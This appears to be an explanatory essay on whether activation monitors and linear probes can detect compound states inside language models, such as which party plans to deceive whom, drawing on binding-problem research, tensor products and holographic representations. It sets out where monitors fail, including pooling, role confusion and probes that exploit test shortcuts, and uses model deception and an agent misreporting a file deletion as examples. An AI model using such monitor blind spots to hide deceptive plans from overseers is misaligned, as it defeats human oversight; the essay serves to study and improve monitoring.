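# Can safety monitors detect compound concepts inside neural networks?

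## Compound states and the monitors that look for them

An activation monitor is a safety system that reads the internal numbers a language model computes while processing text. It raises an alarm when those numbers indicate a state the operator wants to catch, such as a plan to deceive or a request for help with a crime. These monitors are appealing because they can raise the alarm before the model has written anything.

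Many of the states worth catching are compounds, whose parts are alarming only in combination. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "the model plans to deceive the user" with "the user plans to deceive the model". Both sentences contain the same four concepts (model, user, plan, deceive). They differ only in who deceives whom, but an operator would want to respond to them quite differently.

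*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) gives a second pair. A security analyst asks for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised incident response, the investigation that follows a break-in. Someone else asks for help adapting the same program for unauthorised use. The technical vocabulary can be nearly identical, but the model should answer the first request and refuse the second. Schwarz writes the dependence as H = h(T, I, C), where H is the label (harmful or harmless), T the text of the request, I the intent behind it and C the context, including the requester's role, the target and the authorisation. The notation does not specify how the three combine. A requester can falsely claim authorisation in the text, and a monitor cannot recover a fact from the model's activations if that fact never reached the model.

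### Three grades of compound

The weakest kind of compound is co-occurrence, which requires only that all the parts be present somewhere in the text or the activations. A monitor for co-occurrence needs one detector per part and a rule that fires when all the detectors do. It gives the same result for both examples in the deception pair, because they contain the same parts. It does little better on the malware pair. Both requests mention a malicious program and a target, and the analyst, who is investigating an unauthorised intrusion, may well use the word "unauthorised" too.

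Conjunction is stricter, because the same thing has to have both properties, as in "a request that is harmful and real". Suppose the analyst writes that an intruder adapted a program for unauthorised use, and asks what the program does. Adaptation and lack of authorisation are properties of the intruder's past act, while the analyst requests only an explanation. To let this through, a monitor has to detect whether the *requested* act is itself both an adaptation and unauthorised, not just whether both properties appear in the same paragraph.

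The most demanding grade is the binding of roles and fillers. A role is a position in a structure, such as "the deceiver", and a filler is the entity that occupies it. Binding is whatever in a representation records which entity fills which role or, more generally, which parts belong together. Without it, a monitor cannot tell the two cases in the deception pair apart. The malware pair also involves roles when the target matters, since the analyst is studying a program that attacked their own employer and the other requester wants to use it against someone else.

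When there is only one act of deception, a monitor can reduce binding to conjunction by checking whether a single entity is both "the model" and "a deceiver". This check is not enough when there are two. If the model plans to deceive the user while the user plans to deceive a colleague, both are deceivers, and the monitor still needs to determine which deceiver goes with which victim. The transcript of an AI agent that has worked for hours with several people can contain many such acts.

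### What a monitor has to work with

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation. Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that Dawlah and colleagues tested, has 64 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers. The residual stream is the running activation vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes it as a communication channel between layers, an idea the paper credits in part to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Later layers use what earlier layers have added to the stream, and a monitor can read it too.

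Properties of the input often correspond to directions in this space of activations. A feature direction is one whose strength tracks a single property, say whether the text is in French. On the simplest picture, an activation x is a weighted sum of such directions:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a unit vector, and each weight a is the strength of the corresponding feature in the current text. To read feature j, we take the inner product of x with vⱼ. The result is aⱼ plus interference, which is a small contribution from every other active feature whose direction is not exactly perpendicular to vⱼ.

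Networks tolerate interference between features because they can then store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles to one another. Superposition helps when features are sparse, because two features that are seldom active together seldom interfere.

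A more important drawback of a plain sum here is that it doesn't record which concept plays which role. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, adding the duck vector to the capybara vector gives the same total whichever animal is sitting on the other. Likewise, the vectors for "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" add up to the same activation for both sentences of the deception pair. If a network stored only this sum, no monitor could tell the two sentences apart, however well it was trained.

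A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then try to work out what each entry stands for, hoping the entries match the features the model uses.

The simplest working monitor is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Schwarz builds one by reducing each request to a single vector, averaging the vectors for 100 harmful requests and for 100 harmless ones separately, and using the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. The score of a new request is the inner product of its vector with that direction. The monitor flags every request that scores above a threshold, which Schwarz sets so that about 95% of the harmful requests in a separate calibration set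 exceed it.

Three numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-block rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags at the same threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

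A monitor can have a high AUROC and still work poorly as an alarm. Suppose four harmful requests score 9, 8, 7 and 4, and four harmless requests on the same topics score 6, 5, 2 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.875. Each harmful request also scores higher than its own counterpart (9 against 6, 8 against 5, and so on). But to catch all four harmful requests, an operator has to set the threshold just below 4, which also blocks half of the harmless ones. A threshold between 6 and 7 blocks no harmless requests but misses one of the four harmful ones.

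So when a monitor fails on a compound, it helps to find out why. The information may be missing from the network, as when nobody can verify an authorisation from the text. The information may also be in the network but not in the part the monitor reads. Dawlah and colleagues could read roles from the full residual stream but hardly at all from a small slice of it that others had proposed for monitoring. Or the monitor may read something useful and still give an unusable alarm, as Schwarz found for several probes on requests that shared a topic.

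### Compositional and holistic codes

A network that represents a compound can do so in two ways. A compositional code builds the compound from the reusable codes of its parts by a general rule. A holistic code gives the compound its own direction, which cannot be derived from the codes of the parts. The difference matters for compounds that were absent from a monitor's training data. A probe that has learned the parts and the rule may recognise a new compound if the code is compositional. If the code is holistic, the new compound has a direction that the probe has had no opportunity to learn.

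People confuse this distinction with two similar-looking ones: whether one neuron or many represent a feature, and whether a linear probe can read the feature. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, describes four ways of encoding coloured shapes, borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, that show how much the distinctions differ.

| Code | What the neurons do | Kind of code | Can a linear probe read a colour? |
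|---|---|---|---|
| Local | One neuron for each pair, such as "red circle" | Holistic | Yes, by adding up the neurons for all pairs of that colour |
| Semi-local | One neuron for each colour and one for each shape | Compositional | Yes, from one neuron |
| Semi-distributed | A few shared neurons for each colour, and a few for each shape | Compositional | Yes, along a direction |
| Dense | An arbitrary pattern over four neurons for each pair | Holistic | For most colours, no |

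Both holistic codes give each pair its own representation, but one uses a single neuron and the other uses a pattern over four. The number of neurons a code uses therefore does not determine whether it is compositional.

A linear probe's success also doesn't show that a network represents the compound concept itself. Olah points out that a linear probe for "red" succeeds on the local code, although nothing in that code stands for red as such. Similarly, a probe could detect "harmful" very accurately in a network that has only separate, unrelated codes for phishing, malware and a dozen other offences. Its accuracy on those offences would be little evidence of how well it would detect a new one.

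Conversely, a linear probe cannot detect some compounds in a compositional code. For example, no linear probe on the semi-local code can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. If the probe gives the neurons for black, white, circle and triangle the weights b, w, c and t, with threshold τ, then firing for the first two compounds requires b + c > τ and w + t > τ, so the four weights must add up to more than 2τ. Not firing for the other two requires b + t ≤ τ and w + c ≤ τ, so the same weights must add up to at most 2τ, which contradicts the first requirement. A linear probe on the local code can easily do this task by picking out the two pairs it needs.

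A bound compound can therefore still be decomposable. A network might bind the model to the role of deceiver using a rule that works for any entity and any role, such as changing each entity's vector according to its role and then adding the results. Tensor products and other binding schemes provide such rules. The compound is then both fully bound and fully compositional, and someone who knows the rule can decompose it.

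### The binding problem

The worry about binding began in research on the brain. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that the conventional theory of his day ran into difficulties because it could not express relations between active cells, such as two cells representing parts of the same object. He proposed that synapses switch rapidly between a conducting and a non-conducting state, controlled by temporal correlations between the cells' signals.

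Psychologists found the same problem in perception. People sometimes see the right colours and shapes in the wrong combinations, errors known as illusory conjunctions. *The Binding Problem* (Treisman, 1996) lists candidate mechanisms for keeping an object's features together: cells tuned to particular conjunctions, spatial attention, and synchronised firing across separate brain areas. A cell tuned to one conjunction is a small-scale holistic code. The other two mechanisms leave the features reusable and add a way to group them.

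In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* extended the argument to artificial networks. It attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units, starting from a regularity they called systematicity: anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, but mysterious if each thought is a separate node in a network, with no part in common with any other. Spreading a node over many units doesn't solve the problem. It gives the node physical parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that real constituents must themselves mean something.

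They also considered an obvious repair, putting the roles into the features. "John loves Mary" becomes the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, which separates it from "Mary loves John". Similarly, a network could have a feature for "model-as-deceiver". But once a second fact is added, that Bill hates Sally, you can't tell from the combined set whether Mary is loved or hated, so it fits "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well. Finer features such as "John-agent-hates-Mary-object" would fix this, but the network would need about as many of them as a language has sentences. And since "John-agent" and "John-patient" would be unrelated primitives, a network could have one without the other, so systematicity would remain unexplained.

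The first half of this argument matters more for monitors. A probe for "model-as-deceiver" may do well on single sentences and still fail on a transcript in which several parties are plotting against one another. The second half depends on how systematic a given network is, which experiments would have to determine. Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about human thought, and they accepted that a network could *implement* a symbol system. They claimed that the symbols, rather than the network, would then explain the thinking.

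Their opponents replied that a network can be compositional in another way. A written sentence about Mary contains the word "Mary", but a vector can be compositional without containing its parts, if one general procedure builds it from them and another recovers them. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, van Gelder argued along these lines that there are two styles of compositionality, one typical of connectionist models and the other of symbolic systems. Several researchers built networks meant to meet the challenge, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), whether any had succeeded was still in dispute six years later.

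Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, brought the problem to modern deep learning and blamed it for networks' failure to generalise as people do. In their example, a network with separate features for colour and shape is shown a red apple next to a green pear. It activates red, green, apple and pear, but the same four features would also be active for a green apple and a red pear. The older literature calls this the "superposition catastrophe", which is different from superposition in the sense of storing many directions in few dimensions. Greff and colleagues divide the problem into forming separate entities from raw input, keeping them separate in the representation (the part a monitor depends on most), and using them in new inferences.

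They identified routing as the cause. Training fixes a network's weights, and the weights largely determine where information goes, so the network cannot regroup features for each scene. That is too pessimistic for today's language models, because attention in a transformer moves information between token positions depending on the text. Dawlah and colleagues applied a linear probe to the full residual stream and could read who had acted on whom almost without error, at least for pairs of entities in the probe's training data.

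## Theory: what a monitor can read under each way of encoding a compound

Dawlah and colleagues used a linear probe to recover who had acted on whom from a network's activations. This showed that the activations contained the roles, but not how the network tied those roles to the entities, because the probe could have succeeded with either a compositional or a holistic code.

For each of the main proposals for how a network encodes a compound, simple algebra gives a monitor that would work and the inputs on which it should fail. The algebra is easiest when the vectors for different features have length 1 and are perpendicular, so that they don't interfere with each other. Real networks satisfy this only approximately, and they may use several encodings at once.

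### A sum of the parts

Suppose an activation h contains property A at strength a and property B at strength b:

h = a·v_A + b·v_B

Let A be "harmful" and B be "real", as opposed to fictional. A linear probe along v_A + v_B gives the score a + b. If the strengths a and b can only be 0 or 1, a request that is both harmful and real scores 2, a request with only one of the properties scores 1, and a request with neither scores 0. A threshold of 1.5 separates requests with both properties from all the others, so a linear probe can detect a conjunction in a plain sum when there is only one item to judge.

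This fails when the properties vary in strength. A gruesome horror story might have a = 2 and b = 0, which also gives a score of 2. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem if either property can be strong by itself. The point (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so its linear score is the average of theirs. If (1, 1) scores above the threshold, at least one of the other two points must too.

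The product a·b does separate them, since it is 1 at the midpoint and 0 at both ends. A monitor can compute it with two linear probes and one multiplication. But the product can also be 1 when only one concept is present, for example when "harmful" has a strength of 10 and interference along "real" adds 0.1. A safer monitor compares each strength with its own threshold and raises the alarm only when both exceed their thresholds.

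Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two properties is present, is harder still. An operator might use it to detect when an AI agent's report and actions disagree, either because the agent deleted a file and didn't report it or because it reported a deletion that never happened. No linear probe can read it, for the same reason that none could pick out the black circles and white triangles. The formula a + b − 2ab, which again includes a product, gives the right answer when both strengths are 0 or 1.

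In all these cases the information is in the activation and the monitor only needs a better rule. With two items, the information itself can disappear, as with the red apple and the green pear. Suppose one user asks for a poisoning scene for a novel and for a cake recipe to use at home. Another asks how to poison a neighbour and wants a scene in which two characters bake a cake. The first text contains {harmful and fictional, harmless and real}, and the second contains {harmful and real, harmless and fictional}. If the network adds everything up, both texts give

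h = v_harmful + v_harmless + v_fictional + v_real

Any monitor that reads only h, however sophisticated, must treat the two users alike.

A monitor can also cause this loss by pooling, which means combining the activations at many tokens into one vector. Suppose the network keeps the pairings at single tokens, so the novelist's text has v_harmful + v_fictional at a token in the poisoning request and v_harmless + v_real at a token in the cake request. These two activations average to half the sum above, and so do the second user's. A probe along v_harmful + v_real can still tell the users apart if the monitor applies it to each token and keeps the highest score, which is 1 for the novelist and 2 for the poisoner. Averaging the token scores fails because the probe is linear, so the average score equals the score of the average activation, which is 1 for both users.

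### A direction for every compound

A network could avoid these confusions by giving each compound a direction of its own:

h = sum of c_ij·v_ij over all pairs of properties i and j

Here c_ij is 1 when the same item has both properties. The novelist's text now produces the vector v_(harmful, fictional) + v_(harmless, real), and the poisoner's produces v_(harmful, real) + v_(harmless, fictional). These vectors differ, consistent with Olah's remark that a code with one neuron per combination can represent arbitrary sets of objects. The monitor is a single linear probe along v_(harmful, real), which scores 1 for the poisoner and 0 for the novelist.

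The drawback is the number of directions. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m features, so 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs. If order matters, as it does for deceiver and victim, there are twice as many. If the directions are unrelated to one another, a monitor also needs training examples of every compound it is meant to catch.

Olah argues, by counting states, that composition and superposition compete for the same space, so a network can't entirely avoid this tradeoff. A set of m on/off neurons has 2ᵐ possible states. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ states, so at most m features fit. If the network only has to represent one item at a time, it can assign each item its own state and fit 2ᵐ items, but it then needs a nonlinear step to retrieve them. For example, four neurons can hold four freely combining features or sixteen mutually exclusive items.

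Sparsity eases the conflict. If at most two of 100 features are active at once, there are only 5,051 possible combinations, which 13 on/off neurons could in principle tell apart because they have 8,192 states. The combinations that never occur leave room for other features. The note is informal, and counting states doesn't show that a linear probe could read them, but the count explains why a network might have room for many compounds that seldom occur together.

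The network also has to compute the compounds. The obvious way is to use one neuron per pair, with the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If each input is either 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, that again means 499,500 neurons.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network can compute every pairwise AND with far fewer neurons than there are pairs, provided that only a few features are active at a time. In their construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the features and responds only if at least two of them are active. To read "harmful and real", a monitor averages the neurons whose subsets include both. Suppose there are four such neurons, one of which also receives "poetry". A harmful and real request makes all four output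 1, so the average is 1. A harmful poem that isn't real makes only the neuron that receives "poetry" output 1, so the average is 0.25 when it should be 0, but this is still below a threshold of 0.5. Averaging over more neurons makes this error smaller.

The paper's main result is that about m^(2/3) neurons suffice, up to logarithmic factors, even when the input features are themselves in superposition. For a million features, that would be about 10,000 neurons instead of 500 billion. One theorem in the paper lowers the count to about √m for a single layer with a fixed error. The m^(2/3) count also holds for deep networks that perform many such steps and correct errors between them.

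However, the logarithmic factors are large. In the proof for the simplest case, the width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of m, which is already about five million for m = 1,000. So the theorem describes how the required width grows, but does not establish that any actual model has room for all its pairs. It also assumes that features are either on or off. If one feature has strength 2 and the other is absent, the result is ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1, the same mistake that the linear probe made on the horror story.

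In this construction each pair has its own direction, but the neurons for "harmful and real" are the ones that "harmful" and "real" have in common, so the code isn't holistic. Anyone who knew the weights could therefore write down a detector for a new pair without any examples of it.

Hänni and colleagues also use a stricter standard of readability than is usual for probes. Usually, a feature counts as linearly readable if some threshold separates the cases that have it from those that don't, however narrowly. They require the score to be within ε of 1 whenever the feature is present and within ε of 0 whenever it is absent. With ε = 0.1, every score is below 0.1 or above 0.9, so a small amount of noise won't push a score across a threshold of 0.5. Separability alone doesn't guarantee this margin, and the paper proves that when A and B are merely separable, even another network layer may be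 unable to make "A and B" separable.

By this strict standard, a wide enough layer with random weights also represents every pairwise AND. A probe can therefore read "harmful and real" from a network that doesn't use the combination, and the paper suggests that this might explain why researchers can probe for arbitrary exclusive-ors in language models. An operator can still use such a probe as a detector, but its success isn't good evidence that the model acts on the compound.

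### Matrix binding and echo features

A network can also keep roles apart by transforming each entity's vector according to its role before adding. In the version that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, an ordered pair (x, y) becomes

r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices. Let x be the deceiver and y the victim, with model = (1, 0, 0, 0) and user = (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose A leaves a vector unchanged and B moves its first two numbers into the last two places. Then "the model deceives the user" becomes

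(1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

and "the user deceives the model" becomes

(0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

A plain sum would have been (1, 1, 0, 0) for both sentences. To check whether the model is the deceiver, a monitor can use a linear probe that takes the inner product with A·v_model, which gives 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. An operator who knows A and the ordinary direction for an entity can multiply them to get the probe for that entity as deceiver, with no further training.

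Each role in this example has its own coordinates, but roles can also share the same dimensions. If A and B are random rotations in a space with many dimensions, the vectors A·v_i and B·v_j are nearly perpendicular. Inner products still recover the features, though with more interference because there are now twice as many directions. Each role behaves like a slot in which the network can write an entity. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention layers do something similar when they multiply information from other tokens by a matrix and add it to the residual stream. The match is inexact because the matrices in an attention layer have low rank, so they discard many directions, and the outputs of different matrices may overlap. A monitor might therefore be able to read a role for some entities but not others, because the matrix for that role erases some entities' vectors.

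Matrix binding gives each concept several directions. If a dictionary-learning method such as a sparse autoencoder analyses activations of the form x + Ay, it should find 2m features instead of m, because it should find every A·v_i as well as every v_i. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates "echo" features. Lists of three would give three copies of each concept. Nested structures, such as "the model believes that the user plans to deceive it", could give more. A network might encode a branching structure by repeatedly applying one matrix to each left branch and another to each right branch, and every position in the structure would then have its own copy of each concept.

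Their worked example concerns toxicity. Imagine a layer that adds to each token a transformed copy of the token before it:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + A·tᵢ₋₁

A probe trained on many tokens might learn the direction v_tox + A·v_tox. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt may learn A·v_tox alone if that token is always a harmless function word, because toxicity then reaches it only from the token before. Both probes could do well on their own training tasks, but the second would give a score of zero to a toxic token that follows a harmless one if v_tox and A·v_tox are perpendicular.

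Wattenberg and Viégas are mainly worried about interventions. Subtracting A·v_tox may do little to make a model's output less toxic if the model relies more on v_tox when it chooses the next word. They suggest this could explain why the best direction for predicting a behaviour sometimes differs from the best direction for changing it. For monitors, the example is a reason to test a probe at token positions it wasn't trained on. It would also help to look for a single matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates, which they would regard as strong evidence for echoes.

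### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave roles vectors of their own. The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each entity has a filler vector f and each position in the structure a role vector r, and the network represents the whole as

h = f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, the table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r. For a fixed role, the outer product is linear in the filler, so tensor binding is a special case of matrix binding in which each role vector determines a matrix.

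Let f_model = (1, 0) and f_user = (0, 1), and let the roles overlap a little, with r_agent = (1, 0) for the deceiver and r_patient = (0.6, 0.8) for the victim. With one row for each entity, the two sentences are

| | "The model deceives the user" | "The user deceives the model" |
|---|---|---|
| Row for the model | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Row for the user | 0.6, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

To find out who fills a role, a monitor unbinds it. It needs a vector u whose inner product is 1 with the role in question and 0 with every other role. For the agent, u = (1, −0.75), since (1, 0)·u = 1 and (0.6, 0.8)·u = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Multiplying h by u then removes every term except the one with the agent:

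h·u = f_model (r_agent·u) + f_user (r_patient·u) = f_model

For the first sentence, the two rows give 1 and 0, which is the vector for the model. Smolensky proved that this works without error whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

If the monitor lacks the unbinding vector, it can use the role vector itself. Multiplying by r_agent gives (1, 0.6), which is the model at full strength plus an intrusion of 0.6 from the user. When role vectors have equal lengths, the intrusion equals the cosine of the angle between them, so similar roles are easy to confuse.

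A linear probe can detect whether a particular entity fills a particular role. If the fillers are perpendicular to one another and the roles are too, the inner product of h with f_i⊗r_j is 1 when entity i fills role j and 0 when it does not:

⟨h, f_i⊗r_j⟩ = sum of (f_i·f_k)(r_j·r_k) over all bindings k

When the roles overlap, replacing r_j with its unbinding vector u_j gives the same scores as if they didn't. In the example, the two sentences score 1 and 0.6 with the direction f_model⊗r_agent, and 1 and 0 with f_model⊗u_agent.

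Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, show that this holds even if the network does not store the outer product in its original form. The activation can be a linear map W applied to the tensor product, plus a constant b. As long as W loses no information, a monitor can reverse it, unbind the role and compare the result with the known fillers. These steps are all linear, so together they form a linear probe. A dictionary needs one entry for each filler in each role. With 1,000 entities and two roles, that makes 2,000 entries, compared with 999,000 for a dictionary with one entry per ordered pair of distinct entities.

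#### What a role probe learns from one pair

Researchers often train a role probe on contrasting sentences, say "the doctor deceives the nurse" and "the nurse deceives the doctor". Everything that the two sentences share cancels when we subtract one activation from the other, as Zhang and McCoy show for tensor products in general. What remains here is

(f_doctor⊗r_agent + f_nurse⊗r_patient) − (f_nurse⊗r_agent + f_doctor⊗r_patient)
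= (f_doctor − f_nurse)⊗(r_agent − r_patient)

A probe that uses the difference between the averages of the two classes will have this direction. It doesn't stand for "agent" in general, because it also contains the contrast between a doctor and a nurse. For another pair of entities, p and q, swapping the roles changes the score by

(f_p − f_q)·(f_doctor − f_nurse) × |r_agent − r_patient|²

If the new pair has nothing to do with doctors and nurses, the first factor is close to zero and so is the change. With perpendicular unit vectors, the scores are:

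| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The doctor deceives the nurse | 2 |
| The nurse deceives the doctor | −2 |
| The doctor deceives the chef | 1 |
| The chef deceives the doctor | −1 |
| The lawyer deceives the chef | 0 |
| The chef deceives the lawyer | 0 |

The probe should therefore perform at chance on unrelated pairs, even though the network encodes their roles in the same way. It should do better on pairs that resemble the training pair, such as a surgeon and an orderly. A failure to generalise therefore doesn't prove that the code is holistic, because the cause may be how the researchers trained the probe.

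The table also suggests a better training set for monitoring one particular entity. If the model appears in every training example and its partner varies, the partners largely average out and the direction approaches f_model⊗(r_agent − r_patient). A probe trained this way should transfer to new victims. To detect new deceivers, the monitor has to unbind the agent role and compare the result with the new entity's vector, or build the direction f_new⊗u_agent from its parts.

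#### Where tensor products lose information

Tensor products record which role each item fills, but adding them can lose which items belong to the same event. In Smolensky's example, the roles are "first" and "second", and adding the representations of the pairs ab and cd gives the same sum as adding those of ad and cb, with a and c in first position and b and d in second. Similarly, if the model deceives the user while a colleague deceives an auditor, the sum is the same as if the model deceived the auditor and the colleague deceived the user. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem about role-labelled features. Matrix binding has it too, and no monitor that reads only the sum can solve it.

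Smolensky also describes a remedy, which is to define an element's role by its neighbour instead of by its position. For deception, the network would bind each deceiver directly to the victim:

h = f_model⊗f_user + f_colleague⊗f_auditor

A probe along f_model⊗f_user now scores 1 for the first situation and 0 for the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that such finer features would be too numerous and unrelated to one another. A tensor product answers the second objection because it builds all the features from the same parts by one rule, but the network still needs a role for each possible victim. A transformer can instead represent the two events at different tokens, but then the monitor must avoid pooling across those tokens.

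Capacity also limits what a monitor can read. Exact unbinding requires linearly independent roles, and N-dimensional role vectors allow at most N of them. A network could instead use random role vectors and accept some intrusion of one role into another. Smolensky calculated that in 100 dimensions the expected intrusion is about 0.08, so after about 13 bindings the expected intrusions, ignoring sign, add up to the size of the correct signal. This overstates the total error, because positive and negative intrusions partly cancel. Since errors build up gradually, a monitor that works on short conversations could become less reliable on long ones.

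### Compressing the product

The outer product of two vectors of 100 numbers has 10,000 numbers, and binding it to a third such vector gives a million, far more than the 5,120 in an activation of Qwen3.6-27B. *Vector symbolic architectures* avoid this growth by compressing the result back to the original length. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* traces these architectures to Smolensky's networks. Kanerva (2009), in *Hyperdimensional Computing*, treats several of them as one style of computing, in which operations on very long random vectors produce new vectors of the same kind.

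The best-known compression comes from Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, and uses circular convolution. This operation takes the outer product of two vectors and adds up its entries along the diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. For vectors c and x of three numbers each, the result t is

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

The circular convolution of c = (1, 2, 0) and x = (0, 1, 1), written c⊛x, is t = (2, 1, 3). A sentence becomes a sum of such convolutions, for example r_agent⊛f_model + r_patient⊛f_user. Circular correlation approximately undoes the binding. Correlating the sum with r_agent gives a noisy copy of f_model, and the system then finds the closest match among its stored vectors. Plate calls this last step a clean-up memory. It is essential because a compressed vector contains enough information to recognise its parts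 but not to reconstruct them accurately.

A linear probe can also detect the compound under this encoding. Correlating the activation vector with r_agent and then taking the inner product of the result with f_model gives the same number as a single inner product with r_agent⊛f_model. An operator who knows both vectors can therefore compute the probe from them. A probe for f_model alone would find almost nothing, because convolving two random vectors gives a result that resembles neither.

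Bound pairs stored in the same activation add noise to the monitor's reading. Suppose the activation contains k bound pairs in n dimensions and the monitor tests for a pair that isn't there. Each stored pair adds a random amount to the reading, with mean zero and variance of about 1/n. The variances add, so the noise has a standard deviation of about √(k/n), while a pair that is present adds about 1.

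| Dimensions n | Stored pairs k | Typical noise √(k/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 512 | 50 | 0.31 |
| 5,120 | 50 | 0.10 |

With noise of 0.31 and a threshold of 0.5, about 5% of checks for absent pairs would raise a false alarm, which is a lot for a monitor that checks many compounds at every token. With noise of 0.10, false alarms would be very rare. These figures assume random vectors, and errors become more likely when the vectors are similar.

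In Plate's 512-dimensional simulation, the people share features, as similar entities would in a real network, and this raises the scores of wrong answers. When the system extracted the agent of "Mark ate the fish", the result was most similar to Mark (0.62), followed by John (0.47) and Paul (0.41). When it extracted the eater directly from the nested sentence "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", the scores were 0.27 for Mark and 0.23 for Paul. Results were stronger when the system cleaned up the inner clause before extracting its agent.

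With these numbers, a threshold low enough to catch Mark in the nested sentence would also accept John and Paul in the simple one. Plate concluded that no single threshold suits every case, because the best value depends on how many terms a structure contains and which objects fill it. The alternatives are to pick the most similar candidate, or to make no decision when the top two are too close. A safety monitor could do either, but it would need a list of candidates and, for the second option, would have to allow "undecided" as an outcome.

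The same simulation suggests a problem with monitors that compare a whole activation with a stored example of a bad case. "John saw the fish" and "The fish saw John" had a similarity of 0.33, so the encoding separates the two orders. But "John saw the fish" and "John saw Mark" had a similarity of 0.71. Such a monitor would respond to the shared agent even when the victim, and perhaps the seriousness of the act, was quite different.

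Other ways of binding have similar limits. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) explains why many of these schemes store about 0.5 bits per neuron, and *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) reports later improvements of up to 1.4 bits per component. At 0.5 bits per number, 5,120 numbers would hold 2,560 bits. A pair of items from a vocabulary of 1,024 takes about 20 bits, so there would be room for roughly 128 pairs if the network used the space for nothing else.

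Researchers disagree about how well any of this fits transformers. Wattenberg and Viégas see no obvious way to map tensor-based schemes onto deep learning architectures, whereas Dhayalkar's *Attention as Binding* (2026) interprets attention as approximate unbinding.

### Shared identifiers

In every encoding so far, a compound that the activation represents without loss has some fixed direction, even if finding it takes work. That is no longer true if the network links two tokens by giving them the same identifier, much as a database links two records. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a version in which a matrix A_id extracts the identifier from each token's activation, and tokens i and j belong together when

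A_id·tᵢ ≈ A_id·tⱼ

Intervention experiments suggest that some language models work like this.

Suppose two transcripts each mention a contractor, an auditor and an act of deception. In the first, the tokens for "contractor" and "deceived" both have the identifier p = (1, 0), and "auditor" has q = (0, 1). In the second, "contractor" and "deceived" both have q, and "auditor" has p. The contractor is the deceiver both times. The identifier at "deceived" changes from p to q, but it still matches the one at "contractor".

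A linear probe can't detect the match, even if it reads both tokens together. It would have to fire when the identifiers are (p, p) or (q, q) but not when they are (p, q) or (q, p). This is the exclusive-or problem again, because the scores for the two matches always have the same sum as the scores for the two mismatches. More training data or a different layer would not help, as long as the identifiers vary from text to text.

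The monitor has to compare the two tokens instead. The inner product of their identifiers, (A_id·tᵢ)·(A_id·tⱼ), is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. This is easy to compute once someone has found A_id, but a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, so the monitor also needs a way to choose which tokens to compare. It would make sense to first use ordinary probes to find the tokens that mention deception and the ones that name possible deceivers, then compare only those.

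Pooling destroys the information about who did what. If "contractor" and "deceived" carry the identifier p while "auditor" and "audited" carry q, the contractor is the deceiver. Exchanging the identifiers of "deceived" and "audited" makes the auditor the deceiver but doesn't change the sum over the four tokens.

Evaluations can easily miss this failure. Suppose the network always gives p to the first person a text mentions. If every test sentence mentions the contractor first, a linear probe can succeed by learning that p at "deceived" means the contractor did the deceiving. The probe would identify the wrong person when a text mentioned the auditor first.

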